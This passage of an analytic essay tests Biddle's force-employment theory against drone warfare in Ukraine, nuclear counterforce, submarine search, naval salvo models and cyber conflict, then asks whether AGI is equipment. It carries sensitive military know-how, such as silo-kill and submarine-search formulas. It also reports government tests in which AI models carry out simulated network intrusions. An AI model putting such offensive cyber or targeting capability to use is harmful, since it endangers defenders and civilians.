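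Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023 failed to break through. Early the next year, Biddle's *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum* attributed the failure to "deep, prepared defenses" of a kind that attackers had struggled with for over a century. He wrote that a breakthrough needs a defender whose positions are shallow, badly prepared or badly supplied, or whose troops don't want to fight. Russian forces had met that description in 2022 but no longer did. The last condition, the will to fight, is the cause that Eisler had found missing from Biddle's formal model. Columbia University's Saltzman Institute summarises the essay as offering the best explanation "for now". It is a good explanation, but the Russians had minefields and trenches as well as drones overhead, so we can't tell from the failed offensive how much each contributed.

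### What larger drones had achieved

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues published the most careful sceptical study of drones, *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), just as the invasion began. It applied Biddle's reasoning to the air, arguing that aircraft and air defences compete to find each other while staying hidden, and that drones are subject to the same contest as other aircraft. It used the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over in 2020, to test three popular claims: that drones favour the attacker, help weak states against strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary.

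Azerbaijan's drones destroyed around sixty Armenian air defence systems early in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, and many observers took this as proof that drones had revolutionised warfare. Calcara and his colleagues describe how Azerbaijan converted old Antonov biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them ahead as bait. Armenian crews switched on their radars to track them, which revealed the crews' positions. Most of the Armenian missiles dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and many could not follow a small, slow target. The drones became less effective when Armenia later fielded better missiles and jammers, but this came too late to change the result. Azerbaijan was also the stronger side, with more than three times Armenia's defence budget.

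In Syria's Idlib province, Turkish forces located soldiers through their mobile phones and struck them with drones and artillery. The Syrians then stopped using phones and passed orders on paper, and Turkey abruptly lost much of its advantage. This is close to what Biddle would expect, although Calcara and his colleagues add that the modern system depends much more on technology in the air than on land.

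They studied only medium-altitude drones that weigh more than 600 kg, such as Turkey's TB2, and *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (2023) again limited the claim to this class. The claim has held up well for those drones. Ukraine's TB2s had some successes in the first weeks of the invasion and then became rare over the front. But the drones that now dominate the war are small quadcopters, such as the Chinese-made Mavic, and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target through a live camera. An army can accept losing most of these, so air defences that make a TB2 too risky to fly don't have the same effect on them.

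The evidence from small drones supports some of the three claims more than others. The drones have not obviously helped attackers, but they have helped the side with fewer soldiers, since Ukraine uses them to make up for a severe shortage of infantry. Infantry still have to occupy ground, but they now do little of the killing.

### Who counts the casualties

Rob Lee, a former US Marine at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, has interviewed Ukrainian commanders throughout the war. In autumn 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that he had asked more than 15 battalion and brigade commanders or their intelligence officers what share of casualties drones caused. A year later, The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) reported official Ukrainian totals. The table lists these totals beside two estimates that individual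 Ukrainians gave Lee.

| Period | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Artillery caused 90% of casualties | One Ukrainian brigade commander, looking back |
| 2025 | Drones caused about 80%, with answers from 75% to 95% | The commanders and intelligence officers whom Lee asked |
| Spring 2026 | Small arms caused about 2% of one Ukrainian corps's casualties | The corps's head surgeon |
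| September 2026 | Drones caused 70% of serious Russian casualties (32,739 of 46,230) | Ukraine's General Staff |

The change since 2023 is too large to be a counting error, though the exact share is uncertain. Commanders don't see every casualty, particularly those from long-range rockets. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says it verifies each drone strike on video, but Ukrainian units earn points for verified kills and exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as they can. The fall from 80% to 70% may only reflect that different people did the counting.

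Artillery still matters even though drones cause most casualties. Lee describes gunners destroying the tree lines where soldiers hide, and soldiers avoiding open fields for fear of shells and then walking into mines dropped by drones. When North Korean troops first attacked in Russia's Kursk region, Russian drones kept the Ukrainians from using their artillery effectively. Once the guns could fire again, they inflicted heavy losses, and the North Koreans switched from attacking in platoons to attacking in squads. Drones account for most casualties partly because soldiers now move in groups too small to justify a shell. Lee expects that artillery would again cause the most deaths at the start of a large war involving NATO.

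Russian losses rose sharply in late 2026. According to Ukrainian General Staff figures in *Задава се нов рекорд* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, Russia lost just under 55,000 soldiers killed or disabled in October and more than 60,000 in November. Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026) cites a NATO official who put the losses at about 50,000 a month from September. The official counted all killed and wounded, while Ukraine says it leaves out soldiers who recover, so the two totals should be further apart. The General Staff and the official also both want Russia to lose. Still, the slow movement of the front is consistent with the official's observation that Moscow was accepting heavier losses for smaller gains.

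### How far the danger reaches

Soldiers use the term "kill zone" for the area that drones dominate. Viktor Trehubov, a Ukrainian military spokesman, said on 20 September 2026 that the zone reached 20 km and that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (5 October 2026) gives a width of 10 to 20 miles (about 16 to 32 km) on each side of the front line.

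The estimates vary partly because the depth depends on the target. In late November 2026, Clément Molin, a French analyst who works from public data, divided the zone into belts. Most Russian deaths occurred within 5 km of the front, where Ukrainian drones struck at almost any movement. From there to about 30 km, drones mainly attacked columns and groups of soldiers, though in a few sectors they also hunted individuals that far back. Beyond 30 km, they attacked trucks, trains and depots. In ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, recorded in spring 2026, Lee called these longer-range strikes the main development of the previous six months, with cheap drones hitting trucks 50 to 100 km behind the front.

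Low cost explains much of this reach. One of the drones, the Hornet, sells for less than $5,000 and comes from a company that Schmidt owns, so he now has a commercial interest in the revolution he predicted. Ukraine had previously relied on guided rockets at roughly $200,000 each, about the price of forty Hornets. If only 20% of those forty get through, which Lee guesses is a tolerable rate, eight will hit something. Biddle's point about the foxhole no longer holds at these prices. Lee says an FPV or a grenade from a Mavic is now the efficient weapon against a single soldier.

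### Whether soldiers can still hide

A soldier's chances of survival depend heavily on whether he is moving. CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* reports an unverified mid-2026 estimate by Russian military bloggers that a soldier who reached the front in some sectors could expect to live for 20 to 35 minutes. Ukrainian infantry in the same zone often stay for three to nine months. They live in cellars or in holes under tree lines, and drones bring almost all of their food and ammunition. They get hit, and many come out in poor health, but they would not last a week if the battlefield were fully transparent.

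Moving troops can sometimes hide too. Russian soldiers infiltrate one or two at a time and have walked as far as 10 km past the front line. Lee met a Ukrainian who had walked 18 km to leave his position. These journeys can take days, because soldiers wait for bad weather and follow the route with the most cover. A Ukrainian spokesman told NPR that one group took four hours to move one kilometre.

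Ukrainian commanders often tell their infantry not to shoot at passing Russians unless they come within 20 or 30 metres. A Mavic drone usually follows the Russian infantry, and a soldier who fires reveals his position to the drone's operator. To stay concealed, the Ukrainian infantry have nearly stopped fighting and mostly watch and report, leaving the killing to drone crews.

Drones do not find everyone, and how many soldiers they miss depends partly on weather and season. Infiltration is harder in winter, when the trees are bare and warm bodies stand out to thermal cameras, and easier in fog. On 13 November 2026 Russia attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk in fog. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*, reports that the drone forces' own count of soldiers hit fell from 688 the day before to 437. The count fell by more than a third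 even though more Russians were presumably in the open. A single day is weak evidence of fog's effect, and 437 is still a large number of soldiers to hit in a day.

Finding a target also doesn't guarantee its destruction. In May 2025 two Russian tanks with improvised armour attacked Ukraine's 20th Mechanized Brigade, which used more than 60 FPV drones to stop them. The first tank stopped only because its gearbox exploded.

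### Jamming, cables and interceptors

Each army has tried to cut the links that drones depend on. Jamming drowns out the radio signal between pilot and drone, and it varies greatly along the front. Around Pokrovsk it became so strong that some Ukrainian units could use only FPVs that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, while in Zaporizhzhia radio control still worked. By spring 2026 some units had begun putting terminals for Starlink, the American satellite internet service, on their larger FPVs instead of cable, because a terminal cost about $500 and a 50 km spool of cable cost about $2,300 to $2,500.

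Russia also controlled drones through Starlink until early 2026, when SpaceX, which runs the service, blocked it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the episode revealed drones that pilots could control live at ranges once associated only with strategic weapons. Lee thinks that if anything has been a game changer in the war, it is Starlink, because Ukraine uses it for pilots, ground robots and the video feeds in every command post. Russia has tested Starlink jammers, but a jammer's signal reveals its location, and Ukraine destroyed two of them in 2024. An army can use jammers to protect a headquarters more easily than a whole front. Many attack drones can also lock on to a target and fly the last kilometre without a signal.

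Another defence is the interceptor, a small drone that rams other drones or explodes beside them. Ukrainian brigades often have interceptor teams and radars against the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that Russia launches at cities, and Russia is trying to combine interceptors, jammers and radars in one system. The method has spread beyond Ukraine. In March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, Ukrainians were helping US bases in the Middle East to stop drones. AEI, an American think tank, cites the fighting between Iran and Israel alongside Ukraine as evidence that warfare is changing profoundly. The fighting with Iran is good evidence about air defence, particularly the cost of shooting down cheap drones with expensive missiles. But it adds little to the case for or against Biddle, because defending an air base doesn't test whether an army can cross ground under observation.

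### Extreme dispersion or the end of massed attack

On one reading, the armies in Ukraine are spreading out even further, as armies have done since 1918. Biddle notes that nineteenth-century armies put roughly 1,000 to 10,000 soldiers on each square kilometre of battlefield. That density fell about tenfold by 1918 and tenfold again by 1945, to between 10 and 100. Lee estimated in spring 2026 that Ukraine had five or six infantry per kilometre of front. Even if all of them were within a kilometre of the line, their density would be below the 1945 range. The comparison leaves out drone crews and gunners, but the direction fits Biddle's trend.

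People who follow the war closely also still think it matters how armies use their drones. A speaker in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes Ukraine's improved defence less to the drones themselves than to "a better integration of drones, infantry, artillery and other tools". Lee thinks Russia loses more soldiers than it needs to because it hardly trains companies to work together, and he reports wide differences between Ukraine's best corps and its ordinary ones. Assault units have developed new forms of combined arms. Ukraine may assign four drone teams to support a group of four to eight soldiers, so the pilots and their crews outnumber the infantry. In one attack, soldiers ran across 3 km of open ground with only rifles and a few magazines. When they reached a forest, heavy drones delivered their armour and packs.

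The opposing view is that these methods keep soldiers alive but no longer let an army mass troops or exploit a breach. Lee told NPR in October 2026 that neither side could gather a large ground force without the other detecting it and opening fire. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has written that drones defeat fortifications, armour plate and body armour. Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, argues that constant surveillance has changed both manoeuvre and attrition.

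*Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) uses Lanchester's equations, among other models, to explain why cheap drones threaten the principle of concentrating forces. In those equations, an army that doubles its troops in a sector quadruples its strength there. But a larger force is easier to find, and if massing lets the enemy destroy those troops more than four times as fast, the army would do better to stay dispersed. Because the equations lack empirical support, this reasoning illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it.

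Drones also weaken suppression, because their pilots may be out of range of enemy fire. One Ukrainian unit's pilots fly their bombers from Kyiv, hundreds of kilometres from any Russian mortar. But most FPV crews still work near the front, where the enemy can find and attack them, and jamming can temporarily blind a drone. Suppression may therefore still be possible through attacks on crews and jamming, but so far neither army has managed it over a wide area for long.

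Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, expects the larger change in warfare to come later. He warned in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that autonomous weapons could eventually fight too fast for people to control. People still fly most of the drones in Ukraine, so the war has not yet tested his forecast.

Ukraine's attack into Kursk in August 2024 is the only clear operational breakthrough since the end of 2022, and it fits Biddle's theory closely. The planners kept it so secret that most soldiers thought they had come to defend the border. The attack hit conscripts whose fortifications did not form a coherent system. But Lee adds that Russia had few drones in the area, so Kursk doesn't show that the same attack would succeed under constant surveillance.

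Smaller Ukrainian offensives have since succeeded in places with more drones, near Kupyansk from October 2025 and near Huliaipole in January and February 2026. At Huliaipole the attackers opened a real breach, and Lee thinks they could have gone much deeper if they had had troops to send through it. Supporters of Biddle can say that Ukraine lacked soldiers, an old problem unrelated to drones, but sceptics can reply that nobody knows whether those soldiers would have survived the drive to the breach.

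Ukraine's defence is hard to reconcile with Biddle's theory. The line has fewer than ten soldiers per mile, in scattered holes with few reserves behind them, and looks like one that a larger army should break. Russia has had more troops and has tried for years, but it has gained ground only slowly. Poor Russian methods explain some of this. The rest is probably because drones now provide the depth, since attackers who get past the infantry still face 20 km or more of pursuit, and because pilots can shift to a threatened sector faster than a reserve brigade could drive there. Biddle could reasonably call this a new way to build a deep defence. But then the depth comes from a technology rather than from the placing of troops, as he argued, and the theory becomes hard to refute if any successful defence counts as deep.

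The battlefield is not transparent by Biddle's 2004 condition, since thousands of soldiers survive on it by hiding. But both armies have lost a great deal of capability as he defines it. They can hold ground and inflict casualties, but they take territory slowly and with heavy losses. The lack of movement since 2022 doesn't prove that massed attack is finished, because long stalemates have ended before, as on the Western Front in 1918. It does make Biddle's 2023 evidence, which relied on the advances of 2022, a poor guide to the war that followed.

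A decisive test would be an attack in clear weather by an army with enough trained troops to follow up, against an enemy with plenty of drones. The attackers would need to blind or kill the drone crews across a wide sector and then push whole brigades through the gap. If those brigades kept going for 30 or 40 km, skilled force employment would have restored movement. If well-prepared attacks kept opening breaches but drones kept destroying the reserves on the approach roads, the second reading would be right, even if individual soldiers could still hide well. In the meantime, loss records by unit would help. If well-trained units lose far fewer soldiers than poorly trained ones when moving under the same density of drones, skill still protects them, though a shrinking difference would mean it protects them less than before.

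## Nuclear, naval and cyber conflict

Biddle's theory is about land warfare, so his evidence doesn't directly cover how AGI might affect nuclear forces, fleets or computer networks. Parts of his reasoning may still apply, because defenders in all three kinds of conflict also try to keep targets from being found and hit.

### Why soldiers' methods failed against the atomic bomb

Cover and dispersion work against artillery because each shell has a short reach. If a shell kills exposed soldiers within 50 metres, it covers less than 0.01 square km, and an army can space its squads so that no shell hits two of them. The Hiroshima bomb wrecked most buildings within about 1.6 km, an area roughly a thousand times as large. Squads would have to stand about thirty times further apart to get the same protection. In the late 1950s the US Army reorganised its divisions into five widely spaced battle groups,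 partly so that one bomb couldn't destroy a whole division, but abandoned the design within a few years.

More importantly, an attacker no longer had to aim at soldiers. As South Asian Voices notes, cities were the main targets for the first nuclear bombers and for early missiles, which were too inaccurate to hit much else. A city can't be hidden or quickly dispersed, and shooting down most of the attackers doesn't save it. Suppose air defences destroy 90 of 100 bombers. The remaining ten could still destroy ten cities with atomic bombs, whereas with ordinary explosives they would do damage that people can repair, and the attacker couldn't sustain many more such raids.

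A country could suffer a nuclear attack without its army losing a battle, so skill on the ground was no longer enough to protect it. Mendenhall, in *Fluid Foundations*, writes of the "extreme strength and extreme vulnerability" that came with nuclear weapons. The bomb is therefore a clear case of a technology that changed war even though armies kept using the modern system. But it did not guarantee victory. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, both against opponents with no nuclear weapons.

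### Hiding the weapons that would strike back

Governments that could not protect their cities tried to deter attacks on them. Deterrence requires some nuclear weapons to survive an enemy's first strike, so that the victim can retaliate. States protect these weapons by hardening, usually by putting missiles in reinforced underground silos, or by concealment, by moving them around on trucks or submarines. Biddle's idea of infantry exposure also applies quite well to launchers.

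Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was undermining both kinds of protection. (Press is the political scientist who debated the Gulf War with Biddle, and "counterforce" means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities.) Better accuracy undermines hardening, as a standard formula shows:

chance of destroying a silo = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ typical miss)²)

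A warhead destroys a silo if it lands within the lethal radius, and half of all warheads land within the typical miss distance. If both distances are 200 metres, one warhead has a 50% chance of destroying the silo. If better guidance cuts the typical miss distance to 100 metres, the chance rises to 94% with the same warhead and silo. Silo crews can do little about this, whereas soldiers under more accurate artillery fire can move to better cover.

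Better sensors make concealment harder, and Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. The main objection is that armed forces can use deception to counter better sensors. Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal of the RAND Corporation argued in War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) that AI would help armed forces mislead an enemy more than it would help them see everything.

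An example with invented figures shows how both sides of this argument can be right. A country has 100 missile trucks on the road among 20,000 ordinary trucks. The attacker's software recognises 95% of the missile trucks but also flags 1% of the ordinary ones, so it reports 95 real targets and 200 false ones. Better AI cuts the false alarms to 20, which makes 83% of the contacts real. The defender then adds 300 decoys, all of which the software mistakes for missile trucks. The attacker now has 415 contacts, and fewer than a quarter are real. It could still fire at all of them if it had enough warheads, so decoys only help if they are cheaper than the warheads fired at them.

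In January 2026, Burdette and colleagues, also at RAND, developed the case for deception in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes their idea of "fog of war machines", AI systems that would direct decoys, send fake radio traffic and move real forces while no satellite is overhead. Burdette and colleagues also point out that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, one that no known method always solves quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since computers often find good answers to NP-hard problems in practice. Their stronger argument is that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have.

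Mobile missiles are easiest to hit before they disperse. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime, where a surprise attack would catch them however good the attacker's AI was. If a crisis had already sent the launchers onto the roads, he thinks satellites and AI image analysis could still find most of them, though the defender could take countermeasures. The launchers' vulnerability therefore depends heavily on when a government orders them to disperse, which is a force employment decision.

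A disarming strike would require more than finding most of the launchers. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists tasks an attacker must accomplish simultaneously, including destroying the submarines, destroying the mobile launchers and preventing the victim from firing on warning. If each of these three tasks had an independent 90% chance of success, the attacker would still fail at least one 27% of the time, and might lose cities as a result. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists who think this risk makes even a vulnerable arsenal a deterrent. But a government that doubted its arsenal would survive might fire early in a crisis, so better sensors could be dangerous even if nobody trusted them enough to attack.

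Luisa Rodriguez's podcast interview about AI and nuclear deterrence covers two options for an attacker besides finding every weapon: disabling the networks that carry launch orders, and building defences that stop the surviving missiles. Present defences are far too small for the second option. Pimpale credits the United States with 44 interceptors that each succeed 55% of the time, enough to stop about 24 warheads. He argues that AI could make thousands of interceptors affordable, but that would require large cuts in manufacturing costs that nobody has yet demonstrated.

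### Searching for missile submarines

Submarines are the most secure of these weapons. The Hoover Institution explains that light and radio waves travel poorly through water, so submarines are found mainly by their sound, which sensors pick up only at short range. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites the accident as a sign of how hard these vessels are to detect, even for one another.

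Stefanick works through a search in which ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. Each target patrols its own region of 600,000 square km, and two American submarines search each region at 10 km an hour. They detect anything within 10 km on either side, so the pair covers 400 square km an hour and would need about 63 days to cover the region once. Because the target moves, it can slip into water that they have already searched. The chance of having found it after t days is therefore roughly:

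1 − e^(−t/63)

The attacker has to find all five, so its overall chance is this figure raised to the fifth power. The table's 10 km row is Stefanick's, and the other rows use the same formula with different detection ranges.

| Detection range | Chance of finding all five in 60 days | Chance in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1% | 26% |
| 10 km | About 10% | 77% |
| 20 km | 45% | 98% |

The assumptions favor the searchers, who know each target's region, get no false alarms and meet no resistance. But the table also shows that the result depends heavily on detection range, and therefore on how far AI could extend it.

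The most direct study of whether AI will make submarines easier to detect is *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026). Sanchez reviewed the technologies expected to expose submarines and found that only one, the use of AI to process sounds picked up by passive sonar, could improve detection. He expects the improvement to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. A September 2025 article from City St George's, a London university, suggested instead that networks of sensors and drone ships coordinated by AI might make the oceans transparent by the 2030s. Chinese researchers have also claimed progress with an AI detection system, but Western experts cited by DW doubt that it is an immediate threat.

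Stefanick gives several reasons to side with Sanchez. Neural networks, like older methods, do worse as a submarine's sound gets fainter relative to the background noise. A more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms, and a searcher has to judge whether a submarine is present thousands or millions of times an hour. Large numbers of underwater drones would not easily solve the problem. Following submarines in relays across 10 million square km would take a grid of about 100,000 drones if they could signal each other over 10 km, and the signals might reveal the drones. AI may even help the defender more, because a country can leave sensors in its home waters all year and train its software on the data.

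Both studies assess known technologies. A machine that could do research might find a way to detect submarines that neither Sanchez nor Stefanick considered, though the physics of seawater would still limit it. The studies give good reason to doubt that AI will expose submarines soon, but they are weaker evidence about what an AGI that speeds up science as a whole could do.

How navies use their submarines also matters. During the Cold War, American attack submarines trailed the noisier Soviet missile submarines. The Soviet navy responded by keeping its missile submarines in "bastions", seas near home that its ships, aircraft and attack submarines could defend. Russia still does this, and China does something similar. American missile submarines instead patrol alone across tens of millions of square km of ocean. Both approaches resemble what Biddle describes on land, where armies adapt their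 methods to the weapons and ground they have. But a nuclear first strike has to be more complete than an attack on land. One missed submarine may be enough to ruin the attacker's plan, whereas an attacker on land can break a line without finding every hidden position, and a defending army can lose many of those positions and still hold.

### Fleets and the advantage of firing first

A surface ship has no terrain to hide in. It can use darkness, cloud and distance, turn off its radar or launch decoys, but once the enemy has found it, it stands out from the water around it. Dispersion is also more limited at sea, because an aircraft carrier is a single, very valuable target that can't split up the way an infantry company can split into fifteen groups.

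The Battle of Midway in June 1942 shows how suddenly finding the enemy first can decide a naval battle. Three American carriers faced four Japanese ones. American codebreakers had learned roughly where the Japanese would be, and American scout planes found them first. Dive bombers arrived while the Japanese were still preparing their own strike and wrecked three carriers within minutes. The fourth disabled the American carrier *Yorktown* before American aircraft destroyed the Japanese ship the same afternoon.

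Japan's naval pilots at Midway were among the best in the world, but their skill was of little use once their ships were on fire. Skill still mattered in other ways. The Japanese had planned too thin a search, and *Yorktown*'s crew repaired their ship so well after the first attack that the next Japanese wave mistook it for an undamaged carrier. Force employment affected the battle mostly by influencing which side found the other, and a few minutes were enough to turn a small advantage into a decisive one.

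Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, developed a mathematical model of such exchanges, and Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, used it to compare warship designs. Suppose fleet A has A ships that each fire α accurate missiles, and fleet B has B ships that each stop y of them. If it takes w hits to disable a ship, then one salvo from A has this result:

ships B loses = (αA − yB) ÷ w

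B can't lose more ships than it has, and it loses none if it can stop every missile. The U.S. Naval Institute (1991) published a version that also includes scouting and readiness, as fractions between 0 and 1 that reduce how many missiles a fleet can aim or stop. The table gives results for two three-ship fleets when each of A's ships fires four missiles.

| Situation | Missiles on target | Missiles B can stop | Ships B loses |
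|---|---|---|---|
| B's ships stop three missiles each, and one hit disables a ship | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| B's ships stop four each | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| B's ships each need two hits | 12 | 9 | 1.5 |
| A's scouting is half as effective | 6 | 9 | 0 |

In the first situation, if both fleets are alike and fire at once, both lose everything. If fleet A fires first and its missiles arrive before fleet B can fire back, A loses nothing. CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations*, which applies the model to modern fleets, calls this "firing effectively first". The number of ships also matters a great deal. A fleet half the size of its opponent can match it only if each of its ships has twice the missiles, twice the defences and twice the ability to absorb hits.

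The Naval Institute's article says that studies of the carrier battles of the Second World War support the model, but it disputes one assumption. In the equation, a fleet that has lost half its ships can stop only half as many missiles. Jamming and decoys don't work like that, since a ship's own decoys can protect it however many of its neighbours have sunk. Hughes presented the equation as a tool for exploring such problems, so the model illustrates why naval battles can be lopsided but can't forecast the outcome of a particular battle.

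Advantages that Biddle plays down on land could therefore matter more at sea. AI that helped a fleet find the enemy ten minutes sooner could decide a battle, whereas infantry in a forest might survive even if their enemy's sensors improved as much. Burdette and his colleagues similarly argue that numbers matter in the air, where terrain gives little protection. They estimate that Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51. Under Lanchester's equations, three times as many P-51s could offset that advantage. They expect AI to make large numbers of uncrewed aircraft affordable. The evidence for the equations is no stronger for air combat than for land combat, although open sky is probably closer to the conditions they assume.

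### Organisational skill in cyber conflict

People often say that computer networks favour the attacker, who has to find one flaw while the defender has to protect everything. Researchers still disagree about this, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argued that no general answer exists, because the balance depends on the skills and technologies of particular organisations. She compares what each side gains with what it pays:

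balance = (value of attack − cost of attack) − (value of defence − cost of defence)

The same software can be cheap to defend for an organisation that knows which machines it owns, installs updates quickly and notices unusual activity, but very expensive for one that does none of these things. According to a Belfer Center policy brief on her work, complex technology tends to raise the cost of defence, but costs depend on what each side is trying to do and how well it manages complexity. As in Biddle's theory of force employment, the advantage depends on how each side uses technology as well as on the technology itself.

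Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and became public in 2010. Slayton argues that it is evidence against an easy advantage for attackers, although it is often cited as proof of how powerful cyber attacks can be. In this account, attackers' advantage shrinks when they want to damage physical equipment rather than steal or corrupt data. To damage a centrifuge, they need to know how that particular plant works as well as how to get into its computers.

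When Slayton wrote, the skill in question belonged to people and their organisations. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a model could supply much of it. The institute had simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take human experts about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May the success rate had risen to 6 in 10 in a further test. The model also completed a shorter simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which suggests that physical targets may not stay as difficult as Slayton found.

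These results don't show that the model could break into a well-defended organisation. The simulated networks had nobody watching for intruders, and a real defender might notice a clumsy attempt and block it. An industrial simulation is also easier to attack than a plant whose layout the attacker has to discover.

Other models can already do some of the same work. TechInformed reports that American and British government evaluators tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the deliberately vulnerable 32-step network. Kimi K3 started with access to the network and completed all 32 steps in 1 of 10 attempts. Moonshot later released the model's weights, so others can run it on their own computers.

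This differs substantially from the conditions Biddle describes. A good squad leader takes years to train, whereas anyone with a model's weights and enough computers can run a thousand copies of it. Running many copies also makes up for unreliability. If each attempt succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success and thirty have a 96% chance. Assuming independence is optimistic, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and each failure may alert the defender.

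Defenders can copy skill too. Burdette and his colleagues argue that AI could eventually favour them by writing software with fewer flaws, although an attacker who took control of a defender's AI would gain a great deal. Much would then depend on which organisations used the new tools. A hospital with old equipment and no time to update it stays exposed even if excellent defensive software is available. So Slayton's argument still applies, but the scarce skill would be different. If every serious attacker and defender had similar models, the advantage might go to whoever had more computers to run them on, and preponderance would count for more than it does in her account.

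### What land war leaves out

The land battles Biddle studied give reason to doubt the effect of new weapons where soldiers can use broken ground for cover, each weapon reaches a small area, and methods take years to learn. The atomic bomb overcame the limit on area in 1945, which could not have been predicted from armies' skill in 1918 or 1944. One such case in a century doesn't make AGI likely to be another, but land battles alone can't show that AGI will matter little in war.

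Nuclear, naval and cyber conflict offer mixed support for scepticism about AGI's military significance. Missile submarines give a sceptic better evidence than anything in Biddle's book, because Sanchez and Stefanick examined the actual sensors and ocean. Fleets support the sceptic less, because a modest lead in finding the enemy can be decisive. Cyber conflict is the hardest case to reconcile with Biddle's reasoning. Skill matters in it as much as he would expect, but software has begun to provide that skill.

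## Whether AGI is equipment or a way of using equipment

Cyber conflict takes place entirely inside computers, so software can supply much of the skill, but on land people still have to dig trenches and cross fields. A defence planner who has read Biddle might therefore expect AGI to achieve less than its enthusiasts predict, as earlier technologies did.

### The argument for discounting AGI

*Military Power* is about tanks, aircraft and sensors, so applying it to AGI takes an extra step that Biddle did not take there. A sceptic who wanted to take it could argue like this:

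1. New weapons are decisive only against badly handled forces.
2. AGI is a new technology of that kind.
3. Capable opponents adapt in time.
4. So planners should discount large claims for AGI.

The claim about badly handled forces has good support from land battles such as 73 Easting, and less elsewhere. The atomic bomb threatened countries with excellent armies. Drones in Ukraine have greatly slowed movement, even for soldiers who hide well.

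Whether opponents adapt in time depends on how quickly the threat changes. The Taliban learned to hide their vehicles within weeks. The armies of 1914 needed most of the First World War to learn how to move under modern firepower, and the Iraqi army had no time to adapt during the four-day ground war. If AGI greatly accelerated weapons research, even capable armies would have less time to adapt than they are used to.

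The conclusion also applies to fewer countries than it seems to. Biddle's theory predicts disaster for exposed armies that meet better weapons, so a government can take comfort from it only if its own army is capable, and many armies are not.

But most of the argument's weight rests on premise 2, the claim that AGI belongs with tanks and sensors.

### AI in the weapon and AI in the headquarters

Software that helps a missile recognise a tank is equipment in Biddle's sense. It makes the missile more dangerous to vehicles in the open, and crews can respond by hiding better. Other software might position the reserves, time shifts in artillery fire and alert a battalion when its outposts stop reporting. Officers now do this work, which Biddle calls force employment. If AGI could do it well, his theory would predict a large effect.

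The formal model in *Military Power* scores an army's technology by how recent its tanks and aircraft are, so an army that acquired an AI staff but kept its old tanks and aircraft would have the same technology score. Any improvement would appear in the variables for force employment, such as the share of troops exposed, the depth of the defence and the pace of the attack.

In CIGI's *Obstructive Warfare* (2024), Amos Fox, a retired US Army officer, argues that AI will change war less than enthusiasts expect. His scepticism is mainly about AI as part of a system for finding and striking targets from a distance. He thinks better sensing will make movement deadlier, so armies will fight from fixed positions and move into cities, where wars will be longer and kill more civilians. They will also feed false data to the enemy's sensors. This is close to what Biddle would predict. Fox is more hopeful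 about AI that helps armies master data and tempo, which is where he thinks its real potential lies, though he says armies will need new doctrine and organisations to exploit it.

NDU Press (2026) judges that in Britain's air defences in the Second World War, the procedures and command arrangements around radar were as important as radar itself. One procedure, the "Tizzy angle", told controllers which way to send their fighters. If a fighter and a bomber fly at the same speed, their paths to the point where they meet can form two equal sides of a triangle, so the controller only had to match the bomber's angle. The Tizzy angle was a way of using equipment, but a computer could easily apply so simple a rule. Running on a computer therefore doesn't make something equipment in the sense that matters for Biddle's theory.

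The sceptic can reply that equipment has always changed how armies fight. Radio let tanks coordinate with aircraft, but armies with radios still needed good officers. Black (2025), in *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI*, similarly compares AI with the combustion engine and the internet, although he calls the AI revolution cognitive. The comparison suits AGI less well than it suits software that moves information faster, because a radio transmits orders whether or not they are sensible, whereas an AGI could write them.

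### Which Iraqi errors an AI staff could have corrected

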